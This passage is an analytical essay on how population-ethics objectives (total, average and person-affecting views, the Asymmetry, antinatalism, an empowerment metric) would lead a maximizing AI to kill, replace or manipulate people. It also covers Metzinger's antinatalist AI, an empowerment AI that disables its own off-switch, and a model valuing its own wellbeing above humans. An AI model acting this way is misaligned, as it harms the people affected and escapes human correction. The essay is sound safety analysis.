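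Necessitarianism doesn't help if Dee's existence still depends on what the AI does today. The AI ignores Dee's welfare before the birth but counts it afterwards, because Dee then exists whatever the AI does next. This change is even stranger if Dee's life would be miserable. The AI ignores the 80 points of suffering and creates Dee because the adults gain 5 points. The next day it counts all 80 points, and if it gives the dead a value of zero, it has a reason to kill Dee.

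Wei Dai argues in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* that an AI designed to satisfy people's preferences would not replace us with people who are easier to please if it counted only those alive at the time of each decision. But such an AI should immediately rewrite itself to serve the people alive at that moment for ever. Wei Dai doubts that any utilitarian would want the whole future to depend on whoever happened to be alive at an arbitrary time.

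One reader replied that only a badly programmed AI would do this, since a fixed objective and one that changes over time are different functions. A designer could program the AI to judge each later decision by the people alive when it makes that decision. But then the AI would already give weight today to how Dee fares next year, which presentism was supposed to rule out. Another reader pointed out that people now alive often care about later generations. Their concern would help Dee if the AI served preferences, but an AI that maximizes welfare would count Ana's concern for Dee only as far as it affected Ana's own welfare.

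With a fixed list, the AI would take all 30 points of Dee's life to give Ben one more point. Ana, Ben and Cal will also be dead in ten years. After that, every option scores the same, so the AI would still have all its power but no reason to use it for anyone's benefit.

### The Asymmetry

One response is to count new people only when their lives would be bad. Many people already hold a similar view. They think we have a strong reason not to create a child who would suffer terribly, but little or no reason to create one who would be happy. Narveson discussed the idea in 1967, and McMahan named it the Asymmetry in 1981. An AI that followed it would refuse to create Dee at −8, since 5 points for the adults would not make up for 80 points of suffering. At +3, Dee's own welfare would give the AI no reason to create Dee.

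Narveson defended the Asymmetry by appealing to complaints. If we create a miserable child, that child can justly complain, but if we don't create a happy child, nobody exists to complain. Timothy Sprigge objected that a happy child would have just as good a reason to be grateful, so Narveson needs to explain why complaints matter and gratitude doesn't. Parfit suggested one possible explanation, that an act is wrong if it is bad for people who ever live. Creating the miserable child is bad for that child, while not creating the happy one is bad for nobody who ever lives.

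Arrhenius doubts that the defence can use a familiar argument of Broome's. Broome argues that existing cannot be better for Dee than never existing. If it were, never existing would have been worse for Dee, but there would have been no Dee for it to be worse for. By the same reasoning, existing cannot be worse for Dee either, however terrible Dee's life is. Anyone defending the Asymmetry therefore needs another reason to treat the two cases differently.

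The Asymmetry also leaves much of the non-identity problem unsolved. It can rank an excellent future above a hellish one, but it gives no reason to prefer future people with excellent lives to different people with lives barely worth living. In the depletion example, everyone's life is worth living, so the AI would still choose depletion.

### Why an empty future scores best

No one can guarantee that a child's life will be good. Suppose Dee has a 99% chance of living ten years at +3 points a year and a 1% chance of living ten years at −8. On the total view, the birth is worth 29.7 − 0.8 = 28.9 points. An AI that counts only the bad possibility scores it at −0.8, so it prevents the birth unless existing people would gain more than 0.8 points from it.

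That is a low bar for one couple who want a child, but not for a whole population. With 10 billion births and the same odds, about 100 million people would have miserable lives, and the AI would count a loss of 8 billion points. To prevent those births, the AI would take one point from each of the 8 billion people now alive, equal to about six weeks of a life like Ana's. To prevent a thousand such generations, it would take up to 1,000 points from each, more than three times the welfare in Ana's whole life. Nils Holtug makes a similar objection. If the last people on Earth could found a civilization of billions of happy people and a few miserable ones, without losing any welfare themselves, then under this version of the Asymmetry they should let humanity die out instead.

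A softer version of the rule lets good new lives make up for bad ones but add nothing beyond that. The AI adds up the welfare of all new people and counts the total only if it is negative. The 10 billion births have a large positive total, so they score zero and the AI has no reason to prevent them. This is an improvement, but it means some suffering doesn't affect the score. A hundred children with good lives like Dee's would have 3,000 points between them. The AI could add 37 children at −80 without lowering its score, because the total would still be positive, at 40.

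Holtug suggests counting both good and bad lives, but giving bad ones more weight. If bad lives counted double, Dee's birth would be worth 29.7 − 1.6 = 28.1 points. The AI would no longer prefer an empty future, but it would again have a reason to create happy people and to replace existing people with them.

### Benatar's case against birth

David Benatar, the best-known living defender of antinatalism, accepts the empty future. Antinatalism is the view that it is wrong, or at least bad, to bring people into existence. His main argument compares existing with never existing. If someone exists, their pain is bad and their pleasure is good. If they never exist, the absence of pain is good even though nobody enjoys it, but the absence of pleasure is not bad, because nobody misses it. He concludes that never existing has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage.

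Suppose Dee's +3 a year is 5 points of pleasure minus 2 of pain. By not being born, Dee would avoid 20 points of pain over ten years, which is good, and would miss 50 points of pleasure, which on Benatar's view is not bad. Cutting the pain to a single pinprick would not change the conclusion. The argument applies even to lives that go extremely well, which makes it more radical than his claim that most lives go worse than we think.

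Critics usually attack Benatar's claim that absent pain is good while absent pleasure is merely not bad. If absent pain can be good when nobody exists to benefit, it is unclear why absent pleasure can't be bad when nobody exists to miss out. If both need a person, neither counts when Dee is never born. Benatar replies that his claim best explains common beliefs, such as the belief that we have a duty not to create suffering people but no duty to create happy ones. This gives his claim some support for anyone who shares those beliefs, but other explanations of them, including Narveson's and Parfit's, don't imply that every birth is a harm.

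Benatar also distinguishes a life worth starting from a life worth continuing. Ana exists, so she would lose something if she died, and her life can be well worth continuing even if it was not worth starting. *How To Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory* (2018) rejects the distinction and holds that a life is worth starting if and only if it is worth continuing. This position is simpler, but it is dangerous for an AI that has accepted Benatar's conclusion about birth, because the AI would have to conclude that Ana's life was not worth continuing either.

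### A benevolent superintelligence

Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines an AI that reaches an antinatalist conclusion by itself. The AI surpasses us in science and moral reasoning, as we know, and fully respects our interests and the values we gave it. It studies our minds and finds that conscious creatures suffer far more than they realize and almost never reach even a neutral balance of happiness and suffering. It also notices that suffering has an urgency that happiness lacks, and infers that we care more about reducing suffering than about increasing joy. Since no one can suffer from not existing, it concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future conscious beings on Earth.

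People in the story cannot accept this because of what Metzinger calls "existence bias", an evolved drive to go on existing whether or not it serves our interests. He expects humanity would go to war with such an AI. He presents the story as a tool for thinking rather than a forecast. The AI in it only tries to make our existing values consistent, and he doesn't assume that there are moral facts for it to find.

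The AI's conclusion depends on an empirical premise that Metzinger says might be false. Even if it is true today, the AI might help make it false, for example by changing our brains so that our lives go well overall. Metzinger calls this possibility "Scenario 2", though he adds that wild animals would probably go on suffering. It is an obvious alternative to ending humanity, and the original story needs a reason why such a capable AI would not try it first.

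Gloor, in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, argues that the thought experiment leaves out the most important step, in which the AI's makers decide what it means to work out our values. If the AI infers values from what people do, it will never classify the wish to survive as a bias, because people act on that wish. If it goes by what better-informed versions of us would want, the answer may depend on which of many possible definitions of those versions it uses. The AI's verdict therefore partly reflects its makers' choices. Gloor is sympathetic to the idea of existence bias and to giving suffering priority, but also thinks that Metzinger neglects people's life goals. Someone may knowingly accept a good deal of pain to raise a family or finish a piece of work, and this is not obviously a mistake.

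Gloor would prefer AI developers to seek a compromise that people with very different values could support. That probably rules out universal antinatalism but leaves room for Scenario 2. Metzinger could answer that broad support is weak evidence if everyone shares the same bias. But people who reject the AI's conclusion after hearing its best arguments have some reason to suspect its initial instructions as well as their own bias.

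### From preventing births to killing

Neither Benatar's argument nor Metzinger's story directly supports killing anyone. Benatar argues that death usually harms people who already exist, and that this harm is one more reason not to create new people. Metzinger notes that antinatalists generally do not call for killing, which would violate the rights of existing beings. They want people to stop having children, so that humanity comes to a peaceful end.

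An AI will respect that difference only if its objective includes it. Metzinger's AI becomes an "efficient minimizer" of suffering, and the claim that nobody suffers from not existing applies to the dead as well as the unborn. Unless the AI also valued people's lives or rights, it would have the same reason to kill everyone as an AI with one of the suffering-only objectives discussed earlier.

An AI that followed the simple Asymmetry would value the lives of people who already exist, so killing Ana would lower its score by 80 points. But it would also subtract 0.8 points for each descendant it expected her to have. If it could not prevent their births in any other way, killing her would raise its score once it expected more than 100 descendants.

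## Can any rule avoid all of these results?

Each rule so far gives an AI a reason to do something that most people would reject, and a formula that avoids this may not exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has published a series of proofs that no ranking of populations can meet a few conditions that seem very hard to deny.

### Three conditions that cannot all hold

Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, starts with a version of Parfit's steps to the Repugnant Conclusion that needs only three conditions.

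- Making everyone better off and also adding people with good lives makes an outcome better.
- If two populations are the same size, a perfectly equal one with a higher average is better than an unequal one with a lower average.
- At least one population of very happy people is better than any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.

The third condition rules out the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose 10 billion people at 100 are happy enough to satisfy it.

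| World | Who lives in it | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 10 billion at 100 | 1 trillion | 100 |
| Mixed | 10 billion at 101 and 990 billion at 1 | 2 trillion | 2 |
| Equal | 1 trillion at 3 | 3 trillion | 3 |

Mixed is better than Happy by the first condition, Equal is better than Mixed by the second, and Happy is better than Equal by the third. An AI that gives each world a score would therefore have to score Equal above Mixed, Mixed above Happy, and Happy above Equal, which is impossible.

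Each rule in the earlier sections breaks one of these conditions. The total view breaks the third. The average view, a critical level of 50 and maximizing the minimum all break the first, because they rank Happy above Mixed.

Compromises also fail, including one by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng that Arrhenius (2000) examines in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*. Ng's rule multiplies average welfare by a number that grows more and more slowly as the population grows. The first person might add 1 to that number, the second 0.9 and the third 0.81. If one person has a welfare of 100, adding two people at +1 gives a score of about 92, but adding one person at −1 gives about 94, so the rule leads to the Sadistic Conclusion again.

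The philosopher Theodore Sider devised a different compromise, which gives the happiest person full weight and each happy person after that a fixed fraction of the previous person's weight. If the fraction is a half, two people with a welfare of 100 each score 100 + 50 = 150, while one person at 130 and another at 50 score 130 + 25 = 155. The rule therefore ranks the second world higher, even though it is less equal and has less total welfare. Sider did not endorse the rule because of results like this.

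### The same result from weaker conditions

The first condition is fairly easy to doubt. An egalitarian could say that Mixed is worse than Happy because 990 billion people in it are so much worse off than the rest. Arrhenius accepts that the first condition is the weakest of the three, and has looked for conditions that are harder to reject. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, 2011) uses these five, stated roughly here.

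- *Egalitarian Dominance.* A perfectly equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other.
- *Non-Elitism.* A slight loss for one of the best-off people is acceptable if it brings enough of the worst-off up to the same level.
- *Non-Extreme Priority.* Giving one person a slight benefit is no better than raising some large number of people from barely good lives to excellent ones.
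- *Weak Non-Sadism.* For some number of terrible lives, adding them is no better than adding any number of good lives.
- *Weak Quality Addition.* Adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives along with any number of lives barely worth living.

The proof is long, but its last stage compares five worlds. Levels 1, 2 and 3 are all barely worth living.

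| World | Who lives in it | Why it is at least as good as the previous world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A vast crowd, everyone at 1 or 2 | |
| 2 | A crowd of the same size, everyone at 3 | Egalitarian Dominance, which makes it strictly better |
| 3 | Some people with excellent lives and a smaller crowd at 3 | Weak Quality Addition, with help from Non-Extreme Priority |
| 4 | The same excellent lives, but part of the smaller crowd now has excellent lives and the rest has terrible ones | Non-Extreme Priority, applied many times |
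| 5 | All the excellent lives from world 4, and a vast crowd at 1 instead of the terrible lives | Weak Non-Sadism |

We can lower the excellent lives in world 5 to level 2, a little at a time, while raising enough of the crowd from level 1 to level 2. Under Non-Elitism, each step produces a world at least as good as the one before. The result is world 1, so world 1 is at least as good as world 5, and therefore at least as good as world 2. This is a contradiction, because world 2 is better than world 1.

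Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* gives much shorter proofs of the whole series and corrects an apparent problem in the sixth theorem, Arrhenius's favourite.

These proofs assume that a finite number of slight changes can lead from any level of welfare to any other. Someone could deny this and hold that no number of mediocre lives can match the value of one excellent life. That blocks the proofs, but it is a dangerous belief to give an AI that maximizes expected value, because the AI would sacrifice any number of mediocre lives for a one-in-a-billion chance of creating one excellent life.

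### Does it help to judge acts instead of outcomes?

The theorems so far concern rankings of outcomes and do not directly cover rules about what an agent may do. Some philosophers have hoped that such rules could avoid these results, partly because whether an act is permissible can depend on the alternatives. In an example of Parfit's, if a woman can only have a child with a mild disability or have no child, either choice is permissible. But if she could also have the same child without the disability, choosing the disability would be wrong. Permissibility therefore doesn't put options in a single order the way "better than" does.

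Arrhenius shows that this isn't enough. If we add a fourth world to the first table, with 1 trillion people at 4, an agent can choose among four worlds. Choosing Equal is wrong, because the same number of people could all be better off in the fourth world. The three conditions now take the form "if choosing this world is wrong, so is choosing that one". If Equal is wrong, so is Mixed, which is less equal and poorer. If Mixed is wrong, so is Happy. If Happy is wrong, so is any world of lives barely worth living, including the fourth. Every option is then wrong, but Arrhenius thinks an acceptable morality must always permit at least one act.

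Temkin and Rachels propose that "better than" need not be transitive. The same method works against their proposal, because each of the three original worlds is still worse than one of the others.

All these conditions apply only "other things being equal", which excludes cases that involve broken promises, violated rights or great personal sacrifices. The proof would therefore not cover an AI that could reach Equal only by killing people, but it would cover one deciding how many people should live in a new settlement on an empty planet.

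Risk is another possible gap in the theorems. *Population Ethics under Risk* points out that the usual conditions don't cover how to rank risky prospects, and nearly everything an AI does has an uncertain outcome. But an AI that maximizes an expected score still needs a score for each possible outcome, and the theorems apply to those scores.

### Which condition should go?

The most popular requirement to drop is that a theory must avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) states that a satisfactory theory need not avoid it. Its 29 authors warn against letting "undue attention to one consideration" govern a subject with practical consequences, but they disagree about the conclusion itself. According to the summary in *Avoiding the repugnant conclusion is not necessary*, some of them think it is true, some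 are unsure but would not mind much if it were, and others think it makes no sense.

That is a sensible warning, but accepting the Repugnant Conclusion does not get around the five-condition theorem. Weak Quality Addition is only slightly stronger than a ban on the *Very* Repugnant Conclusion, in which the larger population also contains any number of people in agony. Someone could accept a huge population of mediocre lives and still refuse to add people in agony.

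Knutsson would instead give up the assumption that some people's happiness can make up for other people's suffering. He traces much of the dispute in population ethics to this assumption, and disagrees with people who call the field exceptionally difficult. Without the assumption, there is no reason to accept Non-Extreme Priority when the person who loses out has a bad life. This position is consistent as moral philosophy, but in an AI's objective it would restore the incentive to kill everyone if that were the only way to prevent further suffering.

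### A formula that avoids both conclusions

The economist Sakamoto (2024), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, shows that a rule can avoid both while treating everyone alike, counting any improvement as better and never objecting to a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one. In its simplest form, the score is

f(total welfare) + geometric mean of everyone's welfare.

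The function f always rises with total welfare but never exceeds an upper limit. The geometric mean of n people's welfare is the nth root of the product of their welfare levels. This part of the formula counts anyone whose welfare is at or below zero as zero, so one such person makes the mean zero.

If f is the arctangent, its limit is about 1.57, so Happy scores about 101.57 and Equal about 4.57. Adding more people at 3 cannot raise Equal's score to Happy's, so the rule avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. It also avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, because adding good lives always gives a higher total than adding bad ones, and never a lower geometric mean.

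Adding one person with a lifetime welfare of zero to Happy lowers its score from 101.57 to 1.57, which is below the score of about 1.79 for a world containing only one person with a welfare of 1. Sakamoto gives the example of a "galactic utopia" of trillions of happy people that one such life would ruin, and calls the result unacceptable.

In practice the rule might be even less useful. Cal's lifetime welfare will be negative whatever the AI does, so the geometric mean in the running example is always zero. That leaves only f, which rises with total welfare, so the AI ranks its options exactly as the total view does. It would kill Ben to make room for someone slightly happier. An AI that counted everyone who had ever lived would have this problem from the start, because some past lives surely had negative welfare.

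Sakamoto also proves that the conflict returns under somewhat stronger requirements. Suppose a rule counts every improvement, prefers equality when totals are the same, responds smoothly to small changes in welfare, and treats at least one possible addition of a person as neutral. Such a rule must sometimes prefer adding a worse group of people to adding a better one, or let a vast number of people at some fixed positive welfare level outweigh every other population of good lives, or both.

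### Should a powerful AI have a single score at all?

A utility function puts all outcomes in one order, and Arrhenius's theorems show that every such order violates some strong moral intuition. People disagree about which intuition to give up, so the computer scientist Peter Eckersley argued in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that it would be irresponsible to build one choice into a system with power over people's lives. His argument applies to existing systems as well as to superintelligence, because a hospital's system for allocating doctors' time already trades off lifespan, quality of life and fertility.

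The first of Eckersley's two proposed alternatives is for the AI to use a partial order, which leaves some comparisons open. It has to leave open at least two of the three comparisons in each cycle, because accepting two of them settles the third. For example, if the AI accepts that Equal is better than Mixed and that Mixed is better than Happy, it must also accept that Equal is better than Happy.

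In the second, the AI attaches probabilities to comparisons, such as a 70% chance that Happy is better than Equal. Eckersley also proved that at least one of the three conditions must then have at least a one-in-three chance of being broken. Any complete ranking of the three worlds breaks at least one condition, so the chances of breaking each one must add up to at least 1. For a cycle of n steps, the one-in-three minimum becomes 1/n.

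An AI that cannot tell which option is better still needs a way to decide what to do. Eckersley listed several possibilities, including doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random, and looking for a clearly better option, but admitted that none is ideal. If the AI can estimate the probability that each action is best, it could take the most likely one when its probability exceeds the runner-up's by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. That seems workable in a hospital, where someone is usually available to ask and doing nothing for an hour is often safe.

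One objection is that an AI that leaves a comparison open still fails to meet the condition. The five-condition theorem holds even for rankings with gaps. Leaving a gap is a less serious violation than ranking a worse outcome higher, but it is still a violation.

The gaps are also hard to explain. Arrhenius asks why someone who cares only about welfare, and can compare it between people, could not compare a very happy population with a barely happy one. Parfit's late work offered the answer that two populations might be only "imprecisely" comparable if one had more welfare and the other had more of the best things in life, such as art, science and deep friendship. In the same way, nobody would say that Einstein's and Bach's achievements were exactly equal, but neither was clearly greater.

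Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, replies that a life can contain all the best things and still be barely worth living. Someone might have sixty splendid years and then twenty years of horrible suffering. A vast population of such people still has all the best things, so quality and quantity do not conflict in the way Parfit's argument requires. If that population can outweigh a very happy one, so can an equally large population with dull but slightly better lives, and the Repugnant Conclusion follows.

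Gaps can also let an AI move to a worse plan through a series of switches. Suppose it leaves open whether creating someone with a lifetime welfare between 0 and 50 is better than creating nobody. It first plans for Dee to be born and live ten years at +3, then switches to a plan without Dee, and later to one in which Dee lives ten years at +2. Neither switch is to a plan it ranks as worse than the one before, but the final plan gives Dee 10 points less than the first and benefits nobody. The AI could avoid this by never adopting a plan worse than one it had already dropped, but it would have to keep track of every dropped plan.

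Eckersley also conjectured that an AI with uncertain objectives would not try to disempower people unless they threatened a wide range of those objectives. People who are sure of themselves have done a lot of harm, so uncertainty may well make an AI safer. But people who can switch an AI off do threaten a wide range of its objectives, since it could pursue hardly any of them afterwards. Uncertainty would help more if the AI also believed that people could correct its mistakes.

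### When a small probability decides everything

A designer could keep the single score and include the uncertainty in it. The score would be the sum of each theory's score multiplied by the AI's credence in that theory, which is the probability it assigns to the theory being right.

Take the earlier case in which the energy for Ben's last ten years could support 1,200 years of digital life at +4 a year. On a view that counts only people alive now, replacing Ben loses 40 points. On the total view it gains 4,800 − 40 = 4,760. Suppose the AI is 99% confident in the first view and 1% confident in the second:

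0.99 × (−40) + 0.01 × 4,760 = +8.

The AI kills Ben, although it is 99% sure that this is wrong. It would do the same with any credence in the total view above about 0.83%. With a larger population at stake, that threshold would be lower, so in large decisions the AI would follow the total view even if it had very little credence in it.

One possible repair is to put the theories on a common scale, with each theory's worst option at 0 and its best at 1. The AI would then spare Ben if it had a 1% credence in the total view. It would do so even at 30%, since sparing him would score 0.7 and killing him 0.3. But suppose the AI could also kill all three adults and replace nobody.

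| Option | Only people alive now (70%) | Total view (30%) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.706 |
| Replace Ben | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.720 |
| Kill all three | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

The AI now replaces Ben. The new option scores poorly under both theories, and the AI would never choose it, but including it makes the loss of Ben look small on the first theory's scale.

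Mixing total and average welfare is no easier. Eckersley observed that an exchange rate between the two that seems right for today's population could stop giving the average much influence once technology allowed a much larger population. Eckersley thought that bargaining between theories, or giving priority to whichever theory was doing worst, would still need some version of this exchange rate.

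### Could the AI learn the rule from people?

Many AI developers would prefer not to write down a rule at all. The AI could instead infer its objective from what people choose, or from which of two outcomes they say is better. Eckersley thought this might be prudent, but that the theorems would still apply because people's choices and answers contain the same conflicts.

Suppose 90% of people say that Mixed is better than Happy, 80% that Equal is better than Mixed, and 70% that Happy is better than Equal. A system that must fit one ranking to these answers will fit them best by going against the smallest majority. It will rank Equal first, Mixed second and Happy last, which implies the Repugnant Conclusion that 70% of people rejected. If the survey had included the third question more often than the others, the system might have learned a different ranking from the same people.

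Someone who says "I can't decide" between two worlds may think they are about equally good, or may feel torn between considerations that cannot be traded off against each other. Eckersley noted that existing systems treat such an answer either as a near tie or as no information. Learning from people's answers also means learning from those alive now, which could bring back a bias against future people.

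People's actual answers are not very consistent. In *Population Ethical Intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants to study how people weigh happiness against suffering, whether they focus on total or average welfare, and whether they care about creating new people. Participants thought a population needed more happy than unhappy people to be good overall. They also thought it bad to create unhappy people and good to create happy ones, which conflicts with Narveson's view that creating happy people is neutral.

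Participants preferred both higher total welfare and higher average welfare. In some judgments they followed the average so closely that they preferred to add suffering people to a miserable world if the newcomers would suffer less than everyone else. Parfit had used a case like this to show that the average view is absurd. When the researchers prompted participants to reflect, their preference for the better total grew stronger. An AI learning from these people would therefore need something beyond their answers to decide whether to trust the first ones or the later ones.

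### What language models seem to prefer

Language models are trained on human writing and feedback, so they may already have learned some rule for valuing lives. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure it in *Utility Engineering*. They repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. Larger models' answers were more coherent, so a single utility function fit them better.

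Some of the implied values were alarming. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, appeared to value one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Probably nobody at OpenAI chose these values.

It is less clear that the model "has" them in any useful sense. The researchers made it pick one of two outcomes, so it could not say that all lives count equally. Fitting a curve to such choices and converting the result into numbers of lives can make a slight but steady lean look like a large difference in value. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the results of surveys of language models' cultural values changed a great deal with the format of the questions. A model's answers to a questionnaire may also differ from what it does as an agent with a real task.

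Greater coherence would not make these values safer either. If a model's choices about populations did fit a single utility function, Arrhenius's theorems would apply to that function, so it would violate at least one of the five conditions without anyone having decided which.

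## Which limits or other objectives have been proposed, and do they help?

Designers could give an AI an objective other than welfare, or restrict what it may do to raise its score. The proposals so far remove many of the incentives to kill people or control births. But under most of them the score still depends on who lives and who is born, so an AI that is forbidden to influence this directly has a reason to do so indirectly.

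### Maximizing people's power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an AI that increases people's power, meaning their ability to attain whatever goals they might have. The AI does not need to know what anyone wants. For each possible goal, it estimates the person's chance of attaining it, discounted for delay. In the version they favour, it squares these chances, adds them up and takes the base-2 logarithm. The result, I, is the person's power in bits. Someone who can be sure of attaining any one of eight goals has 3 bits. Squaring favours goals that the person can reliably attain, so two certain goals count for more than four that each have a 50% chance.

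The AI combines everyone's power at a given moment with the formula

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where ξ determines how much extra weight the least powerful people get. An earlier version by Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, sets ξ at 1. Someone with eight options then adds 1/8 to the sum, and someone with two options adds 1/2. The sum measures people's lack of power, so P rises when the sum falls.

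This has some clear advantages over maximizing welfare. The AI never has to judge whether Cal's life is worth living, and it has a strong reason not to sedate Ben, because a sedated person can do very little to attain any goal. In a small simulation from 2025, a robot learned to help a person stuck behind a locked door without knowing where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs it fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way.

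But that simulation had only one person, and the 2026 paper assumes a fixed set of people throughout, so it does not work through any births or deaths. The results below are deductions from the paper's formula for a single moment, with ξ = 1.

| Who counts | Sum | P |
|---|---|---|
| Two people with 3 bits each | 0.25 | 2 |
| The same two and a newcomer with 3 bits | 0.375 | 1.42 |
| One of the two dies and is left out | 0.125 | 3 |
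| One of the two dies and counts as having 0 bits | 1.125 | −0.17 |
| Both die and are left out | 0 | Infinite |

If the AI's objective leaves out the dead, the AI gains by killing anyone, and its score is highest when nobody is left. This is even more dangerous than averaging welfare, which gives the AI a reason to spare people whose welfare is above average.

Counting the dead at 0 bits is much safer. The appendix gives 0 bits to someone who cannot affect an outcome that is certain anyway, which describes a dead person reasonably well. Killing one of the two people would then lower P from 2 to −0.17. But the AI would still kill one person to help enough others. Killing someone with 3 bits adds 7/8 to the sum, while doubling another person's eight options subtracts 1/16, so the killing raises P if it doubles the options of at least 15 other people. With ξ = 2, it would have to double the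 options of at least 85.

Heitzig and Potham prove a related result about reducing a person's options from two to one. With ξ = 1, no gain to one other person who starts with two options can make up for this loss, but raising two such people to five options each can. A higher ξ gives more protection, and at ξ = 10 even unlimited gains to 1,023 such people would not be enough.

### Why every birth counts as a loss

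The fall from 2 to 1.42 when a third person arrives follows from two axioms. One, which Heitzig and Potham call "Disempowerment Focus", requires that adding an all-powerful person leave P unchanged. The other makes P rise whenever anyone's power rises. Adding anyone less powerful must therefore lower P, so the formula in effect has an infinite critical level.

The proof first allows each person's contribution to include a constant, which this axiom then sets to zero. With ξ = 1, someone with X options then contributes −1/X, the same form as the economists' −1/c before they add b. Restoring a constant would again require choosing whose existence counts as good. If each person contributed 1/4 − 1/X, the birth of anyone with more than four options would raise the AI's objective. The death of anyone with fewer than four would also raise it, if the objective left out the dead.

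The loss from a birth can be very small, since a child with a million options would add only a millionth to the sum, and parents who want a child gain an option from being able to have one. But suppose Ana and Ben each have eight options, including having a child together. If the AI takes that option away, each has seven left and P falls from 2 to 1.81. If they have the child and the child has eight options, P falls to 1.42, so the AI would take the option away. It would leave the decision to them only if the child would have more than 28 options.

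The child will also die one day. If the dead count at 0 bits, the child adds 1 to the sum in every period after death, which gives a patient AI a much stronger reason to prevent the birth. If the unborn also count at 0 bits, the AI has a reason to bring about the birth instead, because being born with 3 bits reduces a person's contribution from 1 to 1/8. The AI would then try to create everyone on its list of possible people.

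Heitzig and Potham wrote in 2025 that issues with population ethics might arise in very large settings, as with any other approach, and in 2026 they called such issues likely. One alternative formula in the appendix adds up each person's power over time and could use life expectancy to weigh the future against the present, but it does not cover cases where the AI changes how long people live.

People might also find it hard to correct a mistake like this after launch. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, the AI usually lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because losing its help permanently would reduce their power. They also suggest limiting an AI with other aims by forbidding any action that it expects to reduce long-term power below today's level. If the AI left out the dead when calculating power, this limit would permit killing and could forbid fertility treatment.

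### A ban on killing and coercion

A designer could keep the welfare objective and forbid the AI to kill or coerce anyone, whatever the effect on its score. The AI could then not kill Cal or sedate Ben against his will, but it could still let people die, as in the replacement cases. Suppose only Ana and Ben are left, and Ben catches a curable infection. An AI that maximizes the average welfare of the living gains 2 points a year without breaking any rule if it leaves him untreated.

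The designer could add a duty to rescue people. But no hospital can give every patient all the care that might help, so the AI would still use its score to guide whom it treats. It could also rescue everyone in an emergency while spending less on preventing emergencies. The designer would also have to specify whether stopping Cal's treatment at his request counts as killing him.

Risk is a further problem. D'Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that an AI with appealing moral rules need not be safe, and does not think an absolute ban on killing would solve the problem. Nearly every act has a tiny chance of causing a death, so an AI that avoided this risk entirely could do almost nothing. The ban could be limited to acts whose risk of causing a death exceeds a threshold, say one in a million. But an AI that gained from deaths would then have a reason to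 choose acts just below the threshold, and after a million of them the chance of at least one death would be about 63%.

The threshold also gives no guidance when every option exceeds it. An AI that must choose between a thousand deaths and human extinction should choose the thousand deaths, but a plain ban rules out both. Philosophers have proposed ways to apply strict duties to risky choices, but D'Alessandro reports that none has won wide acceptance.

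A ban on killing would still be worth having. Neglect usually causes death more slowly and less certainly, so people would have more time to notice what the AI was doing.

### Leaving births to the parents

A similar rule would leave decisions about having children to the people concerned. The AI could not sterilize anyone, restrict contraception or force a pregnancy, but it would still have a reason to influence what parents decide. On the total view, Dee's birth adds 30 points of welfare and lowers Ana and Ben's combined welfare by 20, so the AI would give up as much as 10 points of other people's welfare to persuade them to have her. If Dee would live for 80 years at +3, it would give up as much as 220. An AI that maximized average welfare would try to persuade them not to have her.

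The AI might not need to persuade Ana and Ben themselves. D'Alessandro suggests that a very persuasive AI could win over a few leaders, who would then persuade or coerce everyone else. It could also buy up much of what people need to live and refuse to sell it at prices parents could afford. Ana and Ben might then be unable to raise a child, even though no one had forced them to do anything.

Algorithms may already influence people in this way without anyone intending it. *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019), a book on keeping AI under human control, discusses social media algorithms designed to maximize clicks. According to Russell, these algorithms learned to change users' preferences, because people with more extreme views are easier to predict. An AI that gained or lost points with every birth might similarly learn which news stories make people want children.

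A ban on manipulation would help only if the AI could tell manipulation from honest advice. D'Alessandro doubts there is a clear line between the two when an AI is extremely persuasive, since it might get its way without ever lying. A ban on discussing births at all would be clearer, but it would stop the AI from warning Ana and Ben that Dee might inherit a painful disease.

The designer could instead try to make the score ignore births. The AI would predict how many children people would have had without its influence, and it would get no credit or blame for any difference. It would then have no reason to persuade anyone to have more or fewer children. But after the AI had run housing and hospitals for thirty years, nobody could say with much confidence how many children people would have had without it. The score would also ignore the suffering of any child born in terrible conditions because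 of the AI's policies.

### Counting a fixed list of people

Another way to stop rewarding changes in the population is to count only effects on a fixed list of people, such as everyone alive when the AI is launched. Like the person-affecting views, this removes the AI's reason to replace Ben but not its reason to prevent Dee's birth, even if Ana and Ben were happy to give up 20 points for a child. The AI would also still have a reason to kill Cal, who is on the list.

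A fixed list may be adequate for a narrow, short task. A system that schedules this week's operations can count this week's patients, and its decisions will rarely affect who is born. But if a system runs a country for decades and births replace 1% of the population each year, roughly two fifths of the people alive after forty years will be missing from the list, and the system will give their welfare no weight.

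Adding people to the objective as they are born would protect them from then on, but the AI would again have the same reason as a presentist AI to rewrite its objective or prevent the births.

### Settling for less than the maximum

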